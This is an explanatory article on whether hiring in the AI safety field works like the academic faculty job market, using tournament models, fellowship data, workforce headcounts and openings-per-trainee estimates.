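# Is AI safety hiring a tournament like the academic job market?

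## What are the two job markets, and why are they compared?

AI safety is the field of research, policy and support work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It is small and young, and far more people want to work in it than it employs. American universities have had a similar problem for decades. Many people finish a doctorate hoping to become professors, and most of them end up doing something else. Some people who have encountered the competition for AI safety jobs conclude that it is the same as the competition for academic ones.

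The answer matters to applicants deciding how long to keep trying. It also matters to anyone who pays for training, because if the number of jobs is fixed, another training programme mostly increases the number of applicants who are turned down.

### The route to a US faculty job

The academic route starts with a PhD, a research degree that usually takes five or six years in the United States. In the sciences, graduates then normally spend several years as postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, on short contracts in an established professor's group. The goal is a tenure-track post, a faculty job that can lead to a permanent position after a review. People hired into these posts usually start as assistant professors and face the review in about their sixth year. Departmental colleagues and outside experts judge the candidate's research, teaching and service to the university, and senior administrators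 make the final decision. Candidates who pass receive tenure, which a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Those who fail normally get one more year and then have to leave.

Bhattacharya (2025) reports in *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* that theorists in the field reach a faculty job five to six years after the PhD on average. Bhattacharya, an experimentalist, became an assistant professor at Southern Methodist University nearly a decade after a PhD at Brown University, and calls that typical. The years between went to postdocs at Northwestern and the German laboratory DESY, then a fellowship at Wayne State. Disciplines vary a good deal, though, and in economics many new PhDs apply for faculty jobs directly.

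The number of faculty openings depends on university budgets, and even excellent candidates cannot create a post. A department that wants to hire asks its dean for a "line", meaning a salaried position in the budget. The dean and the provost (the university's chief academic officer) weigh the request against other departments' requests. The money comes from sources such as tuition, state funding and endowments. Since a tenured professor may stay for thirty years, administrators commit it cautiously, and a department whose professor retires may not get the line back. In the physics job listings that Bhattacharya analysed, advertised positions fell by about 26% in the 2020–2021 hiring cycle, probably because of the pandemic, although the people who had trained for them were still there.

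### Routes into AI safety

AI safety has no required degree and no single career path. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post written for people who run training programmes, describes the usual order. People first hear about the subject through a video, a blog, a friend or a university group, get serious about it at a conference or retreat, then look for training, and then for a job. Beginners often take a short course on the basics of AI safety, run by BlueDot. Those who want to do technical research may go on to ARENA, a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering, or to SPAR, which pairs beginners with a mentor for a part-time project. The overview recommends these as first steps because applicants with no other experience have little chance at the more selective programmes.

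Those more selective programmes are mostly fellowships. In AI safety, a fellowship is a funded training placement under a research mentor, commonly lasting two to six months. There are fellowships in technical research (Astra, LASR, Anthropic Fellows), in policy (Horizon, GovAI, Talos) and, more recently, in communications, journalism and running organisations. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists entry programmes that accept people from outside universities and AI companies, and finds that most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Faculty jobs, by contrast, require a doctorate.

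MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the best-known fellowships. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers twelve weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Most fellows do an independent research project. According to *Applying to MATS*, they settle the scope with a mentor in the early weeks, write a proposal or research plan, and present a poster at a closing symposium. Over 80% of fellows get an extension of six to twelve months, at $7,680 a month, according to the autumn announcement from MATS (2026). By the time it advertised its summer 2026 round, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years. By its own current count, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field.

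The mentor is an experienced researcher who helps to choose the question and judges the work in progress. Most mentors have other jobs, at AI companies, nonprofits or government institutes, so their time is limited. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* programme page, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. A research manager provides some of the support that mentors don't have time for. The manager tracks the fellow's progress, deadlines and grant applications, helps when a project gets stuck, and meets most fellows and mentors weekly. Research managers do not have to be leading researchers, which is unusual by academic standards, because in a university group the professor generally does both jobs.

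The jobs that follow a fellowship are in quite different kinds of institution. A lab safety team works inside an AI company, usually called a "lab" in the field, on the safety of the company's models. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it heard of two separate tracks at these companies. Research staff test new ideas. Implementation staff build the ideas into commercial products without making the products worse at anything else. A fellowship leads more naturally to the research track, because the companies tend to fill implementation posts with senior engineers they already employ.

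Outside the companies, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do research or test models, and think tanks work on policy. Governments hire too, most visibly through the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities also employ AI safety researchers, some of them in tenure-track posts, so the two markets overlap slightly. All of these organisations also need generalists, who run programmes, operations, recruitment or whole organisations instead of doing research.

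AI safety has no exact equivalent of the dean. A company's managers decide how many people its safety team may hire, and a government institute's hiring depends on its public budget. Nonprofits depend heavily on grantmakers, the staff of charitable foundations who read proposals, investigate the applicants and decide which proposals to fund. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, so a large share of the nonprofit jobs depends on the judgement of a few teams.

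### How many people work in the field

The usual figures for the size of the AI safety field come from two counts by the same author. The first found about 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. The second, in September 2025, found about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. In the 2025 count, the technical side alone has about 70 organisations, many with five people or fewer.

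The author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess of the number of people at each. The count covers only organisations with a recognisable safety focus, so it misses university researchers who study the same problems under another label. Readers also pointed out that it included few Chinese groups. He counted ten people at one university centre, where a researcher there would have said eighteen. Other errors made the count too high. The 2025 list included one organisation twice, and it showed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, although a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work counted as AI safety. The second list was also more thorough than the first, so part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from better counting.

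The largest uncertainty may be how many safety staff the AI companies employ. The 2025 count has about 25 people at OpenAI, 40 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in a March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the number as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff since the 2025 count, but most of the eightfold gap between its two figures probably comes from different definitions of safety work, since the 2025 count included only teams working full-time on safety research or policy.

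There seems to be no full count of people working in AI safety for 2026, and people who study the field's hiring were still asking for one in the spring. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is somewhat over a thousand, but the true number could well be 50% higher, depending on how many company and university researchers you include.

### The case for the comparison

AI safety hiring resembles the academic job market first in its applicants, who are numerous and often good. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager described routinely finding at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance immediately. But recruiters also met applicants who could not talk about the experience on their own résumés,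 and some impressive candidates did poorly when given actual work. Even so, if 20 people look suitable and one gets the job, the other 19 learn very little about whether they are good enough, as happens to rejected candidates for professorships.

Most of the professionals in those interviews had also put hundreds of hours into courses, applications and conferences, and one had spent nights and weekends building tools for testing AI models without pay. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Many of these people came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more frustrated than the average applicant. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a younger applicant who began a full-time career change in March 2025 recalls spending about seven months mainly on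 applications, and concludes that entry-level positions have become practically impossible for entry-level people to get.

Some of those who win a fellowship go on to take several more, which the field calls "fellowship hopping". *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists this as a problem but adds that most of the hoppers are applying for jobs throughout and not getting them. Fellowship hopping looks a lot like a string of postdocs, because each placement is respectable but temporary, and none guarantees the next step. The pay is less similar, because a MATS stipend with free housing is not low pay. In AI safety, the unpaid period tends to come earlier, before people have been offered a place.

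The last similarity is prestige. Bhattacharya describes a "tenure-track or bust" mentality in physics, in which supervisors steer students toward a path that few will complete and treat other careers as second best. In AI safety, the favoured job is technical research. Most fellowships train people for it, and organisers of university groups, who would be natural recruits for running programmes, mostly hope to become researchers instead. Some insiders would rank the people who set an organisation's strategy above researchers, but a newcomer looking at the available programmes could easily conclude that any job other than research is a fallback.

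Together, these points make a serious case that able people in this market spend years competing for a few jobs of one prestigious kind, and that those who miss out may have little to show for the effort. Economists call a contest with a fixed number of prizes a rank-order tournament, and faculty hiring is a common example.

People who reject the comparison argue that the number of safety jobs can grow because foundations and AI companies are spending more on safety each year, while the number of professorships at an established university generally doesn't grow in the same way. They also argue that people who learned machine learning well enough to compete for a safety job but didn't get one can often find well-paid work in industry, and that some safety jobs are themselves industry jobs with industry salaries.

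The third claim is about supervision. Employers interviewed by MATS said they were extremely selective because they had too few senior people, each of whom can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the guidance drops. Such an organisation may have the money for a new post and still turn down a promising beginner because nobody has time to train them.

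## What makes a market a tournament, and what else produces too many applicants?

The prizes in a rank-order tournament go to whoever ranks highest, regardless of their absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen (1981) applied this idea to jobs in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, partly to explain executive pay. When a company promotes a vice-president to president, the salary may triple in a day, although the person's skills haven't. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize. Only one person receives it, but the hope of winning it gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard for years.

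A large number of rejected applicants does not show that a market works this way, because several other things can produce the same crowd.

### The model with two contestants

Lazear and Rosen begin with two workers whose output equals effort plus luck. Effort here mostly means the skills that a worker invests in building before the contest. Luck is everything outside the worker's control, including talent that becomes visible only slowly over a career. The employer sees the output but can't tell how much of it came from effort. The worker with the higher output gets the larger prize, W₁, and the other gets the smaller prize, W₂. The prize gap, W₁ − W₂, is the same however narrow the win.

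A worker whose chance of winning is P, and who pays a cost C(e) for an amount of effort e, can expect to end up with

W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(e).

The worker gets at least W₂ win or lose, so effort helps only by raising P. More effort is worthwhile as long as the rise in P times the prize gap is larger than the extra cost.

How fast P rises depends on luck. Call the workers Ana and Ben. Ana wins if her lead in effort is larger than Ben's lead in luck. Let G(x) be the probability that Ben's lead in luck is smaller than x. Ana's chance of winning is then G(her effort minus Ben's effort), and one more unit of effort raises it by the slope of G, which is the probability density g. Because the two workers have the same costs and face the same kind of luck, they choose the same effort in equilibrium, the situation in which neither could do better by changing only their own choice. The lead in effort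 is then zero, and the density that counts is g(0), the density of the luck difference at zero. It measures how often luck comes out so nearly even that a little more effort would decide the contest. Both workers therefore add effort until

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e),

where C′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of one more unit.

Suppose the prize gap is $100,000 and g(0) is 0.02. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about two percentage points, so the marginal return to effort is $2,000. If luck follows a normal curve, a density of 0.02 means that each worker's luck has a standard deviation of about 14 units. Doubling the standard deviation to 28 halves the density to 0.01, and the marginal return falls to $1,000. The employer would have to double the prize gap to get the same effort as before.

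Suppose that e units of effort cost a worker e²/20, so that one more unit costs e/10. With a marginal return of 2, both workers choose 20 units, at a cost of 20 each. Each then has an even chance of winning, the same as if neither had made any effort. With twice as much luck, they each choose 10 units, at a cost of 5.

Lazear and Rosen show that this need not be wasteful. The employer keeps the output, and competition between employers pushes up the prizes until the workers together receive the output's full value. If the workers don't mind risk, the tournament leads to the same efficient amount of effort as paying each of them by the unit. The argument relies on the effort being useful to someone. A losing candidate's research may well be useful, but repeatedly rewriting a cover letter probably isn't.

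In the model, effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, while their level affects who enters. If an employer adds 50 to both W₁ and W₂, nobody already in the contest works harder, but more people want to enter. Good pay can therefore attract many applicants even when losers earn almost as much as winners.

A tournament also needs a fair amount of luck. Lazear and Rosen point out that if chance plays too small a part, there may be no equilibrium in which both workers choose the same effort. In the simple version, where the workers are equally able and try equally hard, luck alone decides who wins. A tournament can therefore reject people who are just as good as the winners, and many unsuccessful candidates for professorships believe this happened to them.

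### More entrants, same number of prizes

In a larger contest, where N equally able people compete for K prizes, each has a K/N chance of winning one. With 100 candidates for 10 posts, that chance is 10%. If one more candidate enters, it falls to about 9.9%. Each of the original 100 loses about a tenth of a percentage point, and together they lose about 9.9 points, which equals the newcomer's chance of a post. The newcomer's whole gain therefore comes from the other candidates, but the newcomer has no reason to consider their loss when deciding whether to enter.

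Weaker candidates also have a reason to enter. Lazear and Rosen find that when workers know their own ability but employers don't, less able workers would rather compete against the best workers for the best prizes than compete among themselves. Prizes alone then can't sort people efficiently, so employers use credentials and past performance to decide who may compete.

Whether adding entrants to a contest makes each one work harder depends on how luck is distributed. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, extended the model to any number of entrants competing for one prize. An entrant must beat every rival, so extra effort changes the result only when the entrant's luck is close to that of the luckiest rival. If every amount of luck within some range is equally likely, adding rivals doesn't change how hard each person works. If luck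 is normally distributed, each person eventually works less as rivals are added, although total effort still rises if costs are like those in the example above. When huge strokes of luck are fairly common, as they seem to be in the value of inventions, total effort can fall too, and an organiser who wanted more of it would then do better to admit fewer people.

Competition can also change what people work on. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, model researchers who choose between safe projects and risky ones that are worth more if they succeed. They treat junior researchers looking for faculty jobs as having no choice but to compete. In the model, when a large field has prizes for a quarter of its researchers, everyone ends up choosing projects with a one-in-four chance of success, because a safer project would not be impressive enough to win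 even if it succeeded.

Gross and Bergstrom then let researchers settle for a smaller reward that any successful project can earn, as established scientists do when they publish in an ordinary journal instead of a famous one. Suppose again that a quarter of the researchers can win the larger reward. If it is worth twice the smaller one, only half of them try for it, and those who do can choose projects with an even chance of success. Once it is worth four times as much, everyone tries. The number who compete therefore depends partly on how good the alternative is.

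### Why economists model academic hiring as a tournament

In *Who Gets Hired?*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) model hiring into a limited number of positions, or slots. A faculty line is a slot. A school with a teacher in every classroom may gain little from hiring another, however good the applicant is. When employers hire into slots, an applicant's success depends on who else applies. If a better applicant appears, the first may have to take a lesser job or go without one, which Lazear and colleagues call bumping. They mention academia as a market where being bumped could have long-term effects, because hiring happens only at scheduled times and a rejected candidate can't try again the next week.

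Academic work also lends itself to ranking. Lazear and Rosen expect contests in occupations where output is hard to measure in absolute terms but it is easier to say who did better. They contrast salespeople, whose employer can count their sales and pay accordingly, with corporate executives. A young scholar is more like the executive, because a hiring committee can't put a reliable number on someone's next thirty years of research but can argue about which of two candidates has written the better papers. The candidate it chooses gets a good chance of a permanent career, while the other may get another short contract.

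Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, applies the same reasoning to an earlier stage, admission to PhD programmes. Many aspiring economists now work first as research assistants, often for much less than they could earn in finance or technology, to get a strong letter of recommendation. In Wang's model, AI tools that make all the assistants equally more productive do not get more of them admitted, because the number of places stays the same. More applicants have impressive records, so a record of any given strength helps an applicant less than before, and the assistants can end up worse off even though they produce more. Wang also describes a similar change at the five leading economics journals that happened without AI. Submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s while the number of published articles fell, and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%.

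The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a more direct test, because it brought a wave of Soviet mathematicians into the American market. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on similar mathematics produced far less than their earlier records suggested they would. They also became more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or to stop publishing actively. A summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research attributes the moves between institutions to the larger number of mathematicians competing for a relatively fixed number of research jobs. The newcomers' work made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total.

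### Three other causes of an applicant surplus

#### A hiring bar that few people meet

A hiring bar is an absolute standard. The employer hires everyone who meets it and leaves a post empty if nobody does. Suppose an organisation with 12 posts receives 500 applications and finds 10 people who meet its bar. It hires all 10, rejects 98% of the applicants and still has two empty posts. An eleventh qualified person could get a job there without taking it from anyone.

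In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) study contests that combine ranking with a minimum standard. One of their examples is the 142-mile race for driverless cars that DARPA, the US military research agency, organised in 2004. The best car covered 7.32 miles, so nobody won. Prizes in these contests can range from winner-take-all to the opposite extreme, where every contestant who passes gets the same fixed prize, however many others pass. Drugov and colleagues say there is effectively no competition in that case, because each contestant only has to beat the standard.

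Many real selection procedures fall between the two extremes. Drugov and colleagues describe how American universities award pay rises. A dean has a fixed pool of money, only staff who "meet expectations" are eligible, and their ranking determines how much each gets. The organisation with 12 posts would be in a similar position if 20 of its applicants met the bar instead of 10. It would have to choose among them, so the applicants above the bar would be in a tournament.

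Vacancies and unemployed applicants can easily coexist. In the model of Lazear and colleagues, almost anyone can fill an easy job, but a difficult one may stay empty because no able enough applicant happens to apply. Their data from US job postings fit this model. About 47% of postings were unfilled on average, and the share was about 15 percentage points higher in occupations where people typically have a college education than in those where they typically finished only high school. Unfilled posts are thus common even in work where one might expect plenty of qualified people, though part of the difference could come from slower hiring for skilled jobs, so it doesn't prove that employers were holding out for a standard.

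#### A queue for something scarce

Employers can also have money and qualified applicants but lack something else each new hire needs, which economists call a complement. The AI safety employers who said they had too few senior people were describing a shortage of supervision capacity, a complement that limits how many juniors a field's experienced staff can direct well at one time.

Nursing schools in the United States turned down 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, according to *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN). They did so mainly because they lacked teachers, hospital and clinic placements, and preceptors (working nurses who supervise students on the job). Nearly 17,000 of those applications were for graduate programmes. AACN worries that turning these students away limits the future supply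 of teachers, because most full-time teaching posts require a graduate degree.

In any single year, a queue like this looks very much like a tournament, because the number of places is fixed and if one more student gets in, another has to wait. But more teachers and placements would shorten the queue by letting the schools take more of the qualified people who already want to come. In a tournament for a fixed number of jobs, better teaching makes the unsuccessful applicants stronger but doesn't reduce their number.

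#### The same people applying in many places

The last cause is partly that the same people are counted more than once. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to all ten fellowships in a field, and each fellowship has 50 places. Each fellowship accepts 5% of its applicants, but there are 500 places in total, so half of the applicants can get one. An applicant who sees the 5% figure will probably conclude, wrongly, that 19 out of 20 people fail to get in anywhere.

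The acceptance rate in this example depends only on how many applications each person submits. The results below assume that the same 1,000 people spread their applications evenly over the ten programmes and that every programme fills its places.

| Applications per person | Applications per programme | Acceptance rate at each programme | People who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 500 of 1,000 |
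| 2 | 200 | 25% | 500 of 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 10% | 500 of 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 500 of 1,000 |

Acceptance rates can be low even when applicants are scarce. If the same 400 people applied to ten programmes with 50 places each, each programme could accept only 12.5% of its applicants, even though there would be 100 more places than people.

The example assumes that programmes replace anyone who turns down an offer. If each programme picked its 50 people at random without knowing what the others had decided, about 400 people would receive at least one offer and many would receive several. The programmes would then have to make more offers to fill the other 100 places. If they all agreed on the best 50 applicants, those 50 people would receive all 500 first offers. Programmes that had no waiting list, or no time to use it, would then run with empty places even though most applicants had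 been rejected everywhere.

AACN describes its figure as a count of applications, not applicants, and notes that some of the people concerned may have enrolled at another school. Similarly, many of the people who sent the AI safety organisation 670 applications for a single post had probably applied elsewhere too, and the figure doesn't show how many of them eventually found a job in the field. Repeated applications waste a lot of time for applicants and the staff who read the forms, but one cannot add up rejections across employers to find out how many people are left without a place.

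### The five tests

Five questions help to tell a tournament from these other markets. A yes to each of them points towards a tournament.

1. Does the number of places stay fixed when strong applicants increase?
2. Do people win by rank, and not by meeting a standard?
3. Does a large prize gap drive effort?
4. Do losers forfeit most of what they invested?
5. Does one more entrant displace another?

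The table gives the answers one would expect in each of three cases: a pure tournament, a market with a hiring bar, and a queue for supervisors. Repeated applications have no column because they can inflate application numbers in all three.

| Test | Tournament | Hiring bar | Queue for supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places stay fixed | Yes | No, as long as employers can fund more posts | Yes, until there are more supervisors |
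| People win by rank | Yes | No | Sometimes, among those who qualify |
| Prize gap drives effort | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Losers forfeit their investment | Often | Depends on the skill | Less, if they get in later |
| Entrants displace each other | Yes | No | Yes, until there are more supervisors |

The question about places is how employers respond to talent, which is not quite the same as whether a field is growing. A funder might increase its budget by 20% every year regardless of who applies. Places would then become easier to get, but an unusually strong group of applicants would still be competing for a number of places the funder had already set. The best evidence on how employers respond comes from cases like that of the Soviet mathematicians, where many good people arrive for reasons unrelated to the number of jobs.

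Years when applicants are unusually weak or strong help show whether an employer hires by rank or by a minimum standard. In a weak year, an employer that only ranks applicants still fills its posts, while one with a minimum standard leaves some empty. In a strong year, an employer that uses only a minimum standard finds a way to hire everyone who meets it, while one with a fixed number of posts turns some of those people down. Employers' own descriptions of their standards are weaker evidence, since almost any employer will say its standards are high.

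Effort alone is the least useful sign that a market is a tournament. Lazear and Rosen found that a fixed standard can give people the same incentive as a rival, provided the reward for success is large enough. Someone who studies every evening for a year may be trying to outscore rivals or to reach a fixed pass mark. A large gap between the rewards for success and failure matters a great deal to the people involved, but it doesn't show whether they are in a tournament.

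A market can be a tournament in the strict sense without doing much harm to those who lose. The prize gap is the difference between what winners and losers earn, but whether losers forfeit their investment depends on how they fare compared with people who never entered. Suppose that training costs 30, winners earn 150, losers earn 100, and people who never trained earn 60. Losers are 10 better off than if they had stayed out, because the training was worth something to other employers. If winners instead earn 110 and losers earn 60, the prize gap is still 50, but losers are 30 worse off than if they had stayed out.

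Displacement is easier to see for a single job than for a whole field. Lazear and colleagues studied hiring on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace, and checked whether the person who applied just after each applicant was better or worse than that applicant. This changed an above-average applicant's chance of getting the job by about 30%, in both data entry and web programming. It made little difference to weaker applicants because they were unlikely to get the job anyway. By the same logic, weak newcomers do very little to reduce a strong candidate's chances, however many of them apply.

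A freelancer who loses one job on oDesk can bid for another the same day, so being displaced from a job there doesn't necessarily push them out of the market. Applying the test to a field means asking whether the person who missed out found other work in it, and whether the person who got in later created any places, for example by learning to supervise others or by starting an organisation that hires.

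## How do the odds change when a field is growing?

Most people who want to become professors have to wait for a professor to leave. If the number of professors stays the same, one person will eventually replace each professor, so the odds depend on how many PhD graduates a professor trains, on average, over a career. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) calls this number the academic reproductive number, or R0. The term comes from epidemiology, where R0 is the average number of people each patient infects.

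A growing field also has jobs that nobody held before, and they make a great difference to the odds.

### How many PhDs a professor trains

In *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) explains the calculation with figures for MIT. MIT had about 1,000 faculty and produced about 500 PhDs a year, or one per professor every two years. The average faculty career there lasted 20 years, so each professor trained about ten PhDs. One of the ten can take over the professor's job, but the other nine need jobs elsewhere, and other universities have surplus graduates too.

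Larson and colleagues put R0 at 7.8 for US engineering as a whole. In a steady state, where universities replace every professor who leaves but never add a post, this means that only one graduate in 7.8, or 12.8%, can get a faculty job. The 12.8% figure doesn't hold if the number of posts changes.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation with data for 2006 to 2021. For each year they divided the number of new PhDs by the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty, then multiplied by a 20-year career. They left out 2019 because its faculty counts were impossibly high. The resulting R0 averaged 8.1, which gives a graduate a 12.4% chance of a tenure-track post. That chance fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between about 11% and 12%.

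Computer science, the discipline closest to technical AI safety, is about as crowded as the rest. Roy and colleagues report it separately for departments inside and outside engineering schools. Their figures for 2018 to 2021 imply a 12.6% chance of a tenure-track job inside and 12.1% outside, down from 14.2% and 14.5% in 2006 to 2009. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2015) reports slightly better odds in biomedical science, with about one tenure-track position for every 6.3 PhD graduates.

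These numbers depend on how a field is defined. Environmental engineering had the highest R0 of any discipline in the newer data, at 17.3. But some universities report environmental and civil engineering together, and when Roy and colleagues combined the related categories, R0 dropped to 6.3.

### Graduates who don't want to be professors

Neuroskeptic's main objection to R0 is that many PhD graduates choose to leave academic research and never compete for a professorship. Larson and colleagues acknowledged this but did not estimate how many do so. In a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students that Roy and colleagues cite, fewer than half wanted a long-term career in academia. If half of engineering graduates compete for faculty jobs, each has about a 25% chance of getting one, instead of 12.4%.

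That is a large correction, but part of it may be circular. Some students probably stop wanting an academic career because they have seen the odds. A student who would take a professorship but considers it hopeless has still lost something to the competition, even though they would appear uninterested in a survey.

Postdocs' outcomes are a better guide to the odds for people who are still trying for a tenure-track post. About 33% of postdocs in engineering and the physical sciences get one within five or six years of the PhD, according to research that Roy and colleagues cite. Some of these postdocs always planned to go into industry, so the odds for those committed to academia must be somewhat higher, but most of them still seem to miss out.

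### A formula for a growing field

*Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) models the faculty job market, counting openings as the sum of positions vacated by people who leave and new positions created when universities expand. Openings in any field can be counted the same way.

Take a field with N workers. If a share x of them leave each year and the field grows at a rate g, it has xN vacated jobs and gN new ones to fill. If t people finish training each year for every worker, the field has tN new trainees. Dividing openings by trainees removes N, which leaves

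openings per trainee = (g + x) / t,

or, in words, the growth rate plus the exit rate, divided by trainees per worker per year.

If careers last 20 years, about one professor in 20 leaves each year, so x is 0.05. An R0 of 8.1 spread over 20 years is 0.405 graduates per professor per year. With no growth, the formula gives 0.05 / 0.405, or 0.12 openings per trainee. This equals 1/R0 because R0 describes the case where g is zero.

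If the same faculty grew by 25% a year, there would be (0.25 + 0.05) / 0.405, or 0.74, openings per graduate. The odds would be six times as good as with no growth, even with professors training students at the same rate. Growth of just 5% a year would double the number of openings, because there would be one new post for every vacated one. The faculty would have to grow by about 36% a year to have an opening for every graduate.

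A new field can grow by 25% a year for some years because it starts with so few people that a single large grant may add several per cent to its workforce. Nobody expects American universities to grow at that rate, which would give them nine times as many professors after a decade.

The formula assumes that the number of trainees grows in step with the workforce. PhD programmes would lag behind, because students who graduate this year entered about five years ago, when a faculty growing at 25% a year was a third of its present size. For a time, there would be even more openings per graduate than the formula gives. AI safety fellowships last only months, so the programmes can respond to growth almost at once, and their fellows miss most of this temporary advantage.

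### What happens to the people left over

Openings per trainee compares one year's jobs with one year's graduates. Many people who don't find a post in their first year will try again and compete with the next year's graduates.

Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026) studied this build-up in *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*. In their main scenario, 3% of US mathematics faculty leave each year, and universities can hire only enough people to replace them. New graduates and postdocs compete for these vacancies, and those who aren't hired stay in the postdoc pool or leave academia. When more people earn degrees in the model, the postdoc pool grows but the number of faculty hardly changes.

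The result for faculty is close to an assumption, since universities that only refill old posts can't expand however many candidates apply. In the model, a quarter of postdocs leave academia each year, and the rest stay and compete again. Competition remained high even when Babasola and colleagues held the number of degrees constant or reduced it. In the long run, the rate at which professors left and hiring capacity had more effect than the number of people trained.

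The model's mechanism is believable, but the size of its postdoc pool is not a reliable estimate. Babasola and colleagues took their settings from published statistics and their own assumptions, without fitting the model to data on postdocs or faculty. They also assume that 45% of all people who complete a graduate degree become postdocs, although about 80% of these degrees are master's degrees, not doctorates.

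*Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* has a simple example. If 500 new PhDs want faculty jobs each year and only 100 jobs are available, there are 0.2 openings per trainee, or one for every five. After five years, if nobody gives up, up to 2,000 people could be left competing for the next 100 jobs, or one job for every 20 people.

So a low ratio is most harmful when people can't easily leave the queue. If a mathematician spends six years as a postdoc instead of moving to a bank after one year of searching, other candidates have to compete with them in every round.

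### The same formula for AI safety

In the spring of 2026, people who run AI safety training counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected them to take between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows over the year. About seven fellowships for non-research work were expected to take roughly 300 more. The research total is surprisingly large compared with the 446 people MATS had trained in four years. It probably includes some big part-time programmes for beginners.

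To turn these places into odds, one needs figures for the workforce, its growth and its exits, and none of them is solid.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship places | 2,250 a year | Middle of the 2,000 to 2,500 expected for 2026 |
| Growth of the workforce | 40% a year | Average growth between the 2022 and 2025 headcounts |
| People leaving the field | 10% a year | A guess, higher than for tenured professors |
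| Size of the workforce | 1,100 or 3,000 | The 2025 headcount, and a deliberately high alternative |

The growth rate is based on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which reports an increase from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The higher workforce figure allows for people the headcount may have missed and for hiring since then. Some people who run training programmes now speak of a few thousand researchers.

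With 1,100 workers, 40% growth creates 440 new jobs and a 10% exit rate opens another 110. That makes 550 openings for 2,250 trainees, or about 0.24 per trainee. With 3,000 workers, the same rates create 1,500 openings, or about 0.67 per trainee.

Some fellows held more than one place, so the 2,250 places represent fewer than 2,250 people. If everyone had held two, there would be 1,125 people and both results would double. The true average is probably lower than two. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine well-known programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, which suggests about 1.2 places per person. That average may rise as recent fellows take further placements.

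| Workforce | One place per person | 1.2 places per person | Two places per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

The lowest of these results is twice the figure for engineering faculty, but it would still leave three out of four trainees without a job in the field. The highest would mean that AI safety had more openings than trainees. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about how many people work in the field and how many train for it.

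### Why the estimate is so uncertain

The estimate of the workforce's size is the biggest problem. MATS provides a rough check. If 75% of its first 446 fellows work in AI safety, that is about 330 people, or 30% of a workforce of 1,100. The headcount may be too low, or it may leave out some people MATS counts, such as PhD students and independent researchers. Either seems more likely than one programme having trained 30% of the field's staff, though that is possible.

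The growth estimate could be too high or too low. The second headcount was more thorough, so the true rate before 2025 was probably below 40%. But funders have increased their budgets sharply since then. If the field doubled in a year, a workforce of 1,100 would give 0.54 openings per place instead of 0.24.

The guess about exits matters little by comparison. The lowest estimate would be 0.22 if 5% left each year and 0.29 if 20% did. This is because four-fifths of the openings in the calculation come from growth, so the odds would also fall quickly if growth slowed.

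The formula also doesn't account for who fills the jobs. Some go to people who never did a fellowship, such as an experienced software engineer or an operations manager from another charity. If half the openings went to such people, every figure in the table would be halved for the fellows. About 500 of the 1,100 workers are also outside technical research. Some do policy research, which several fellowships train people for, but others do jobs that few research fellows want.

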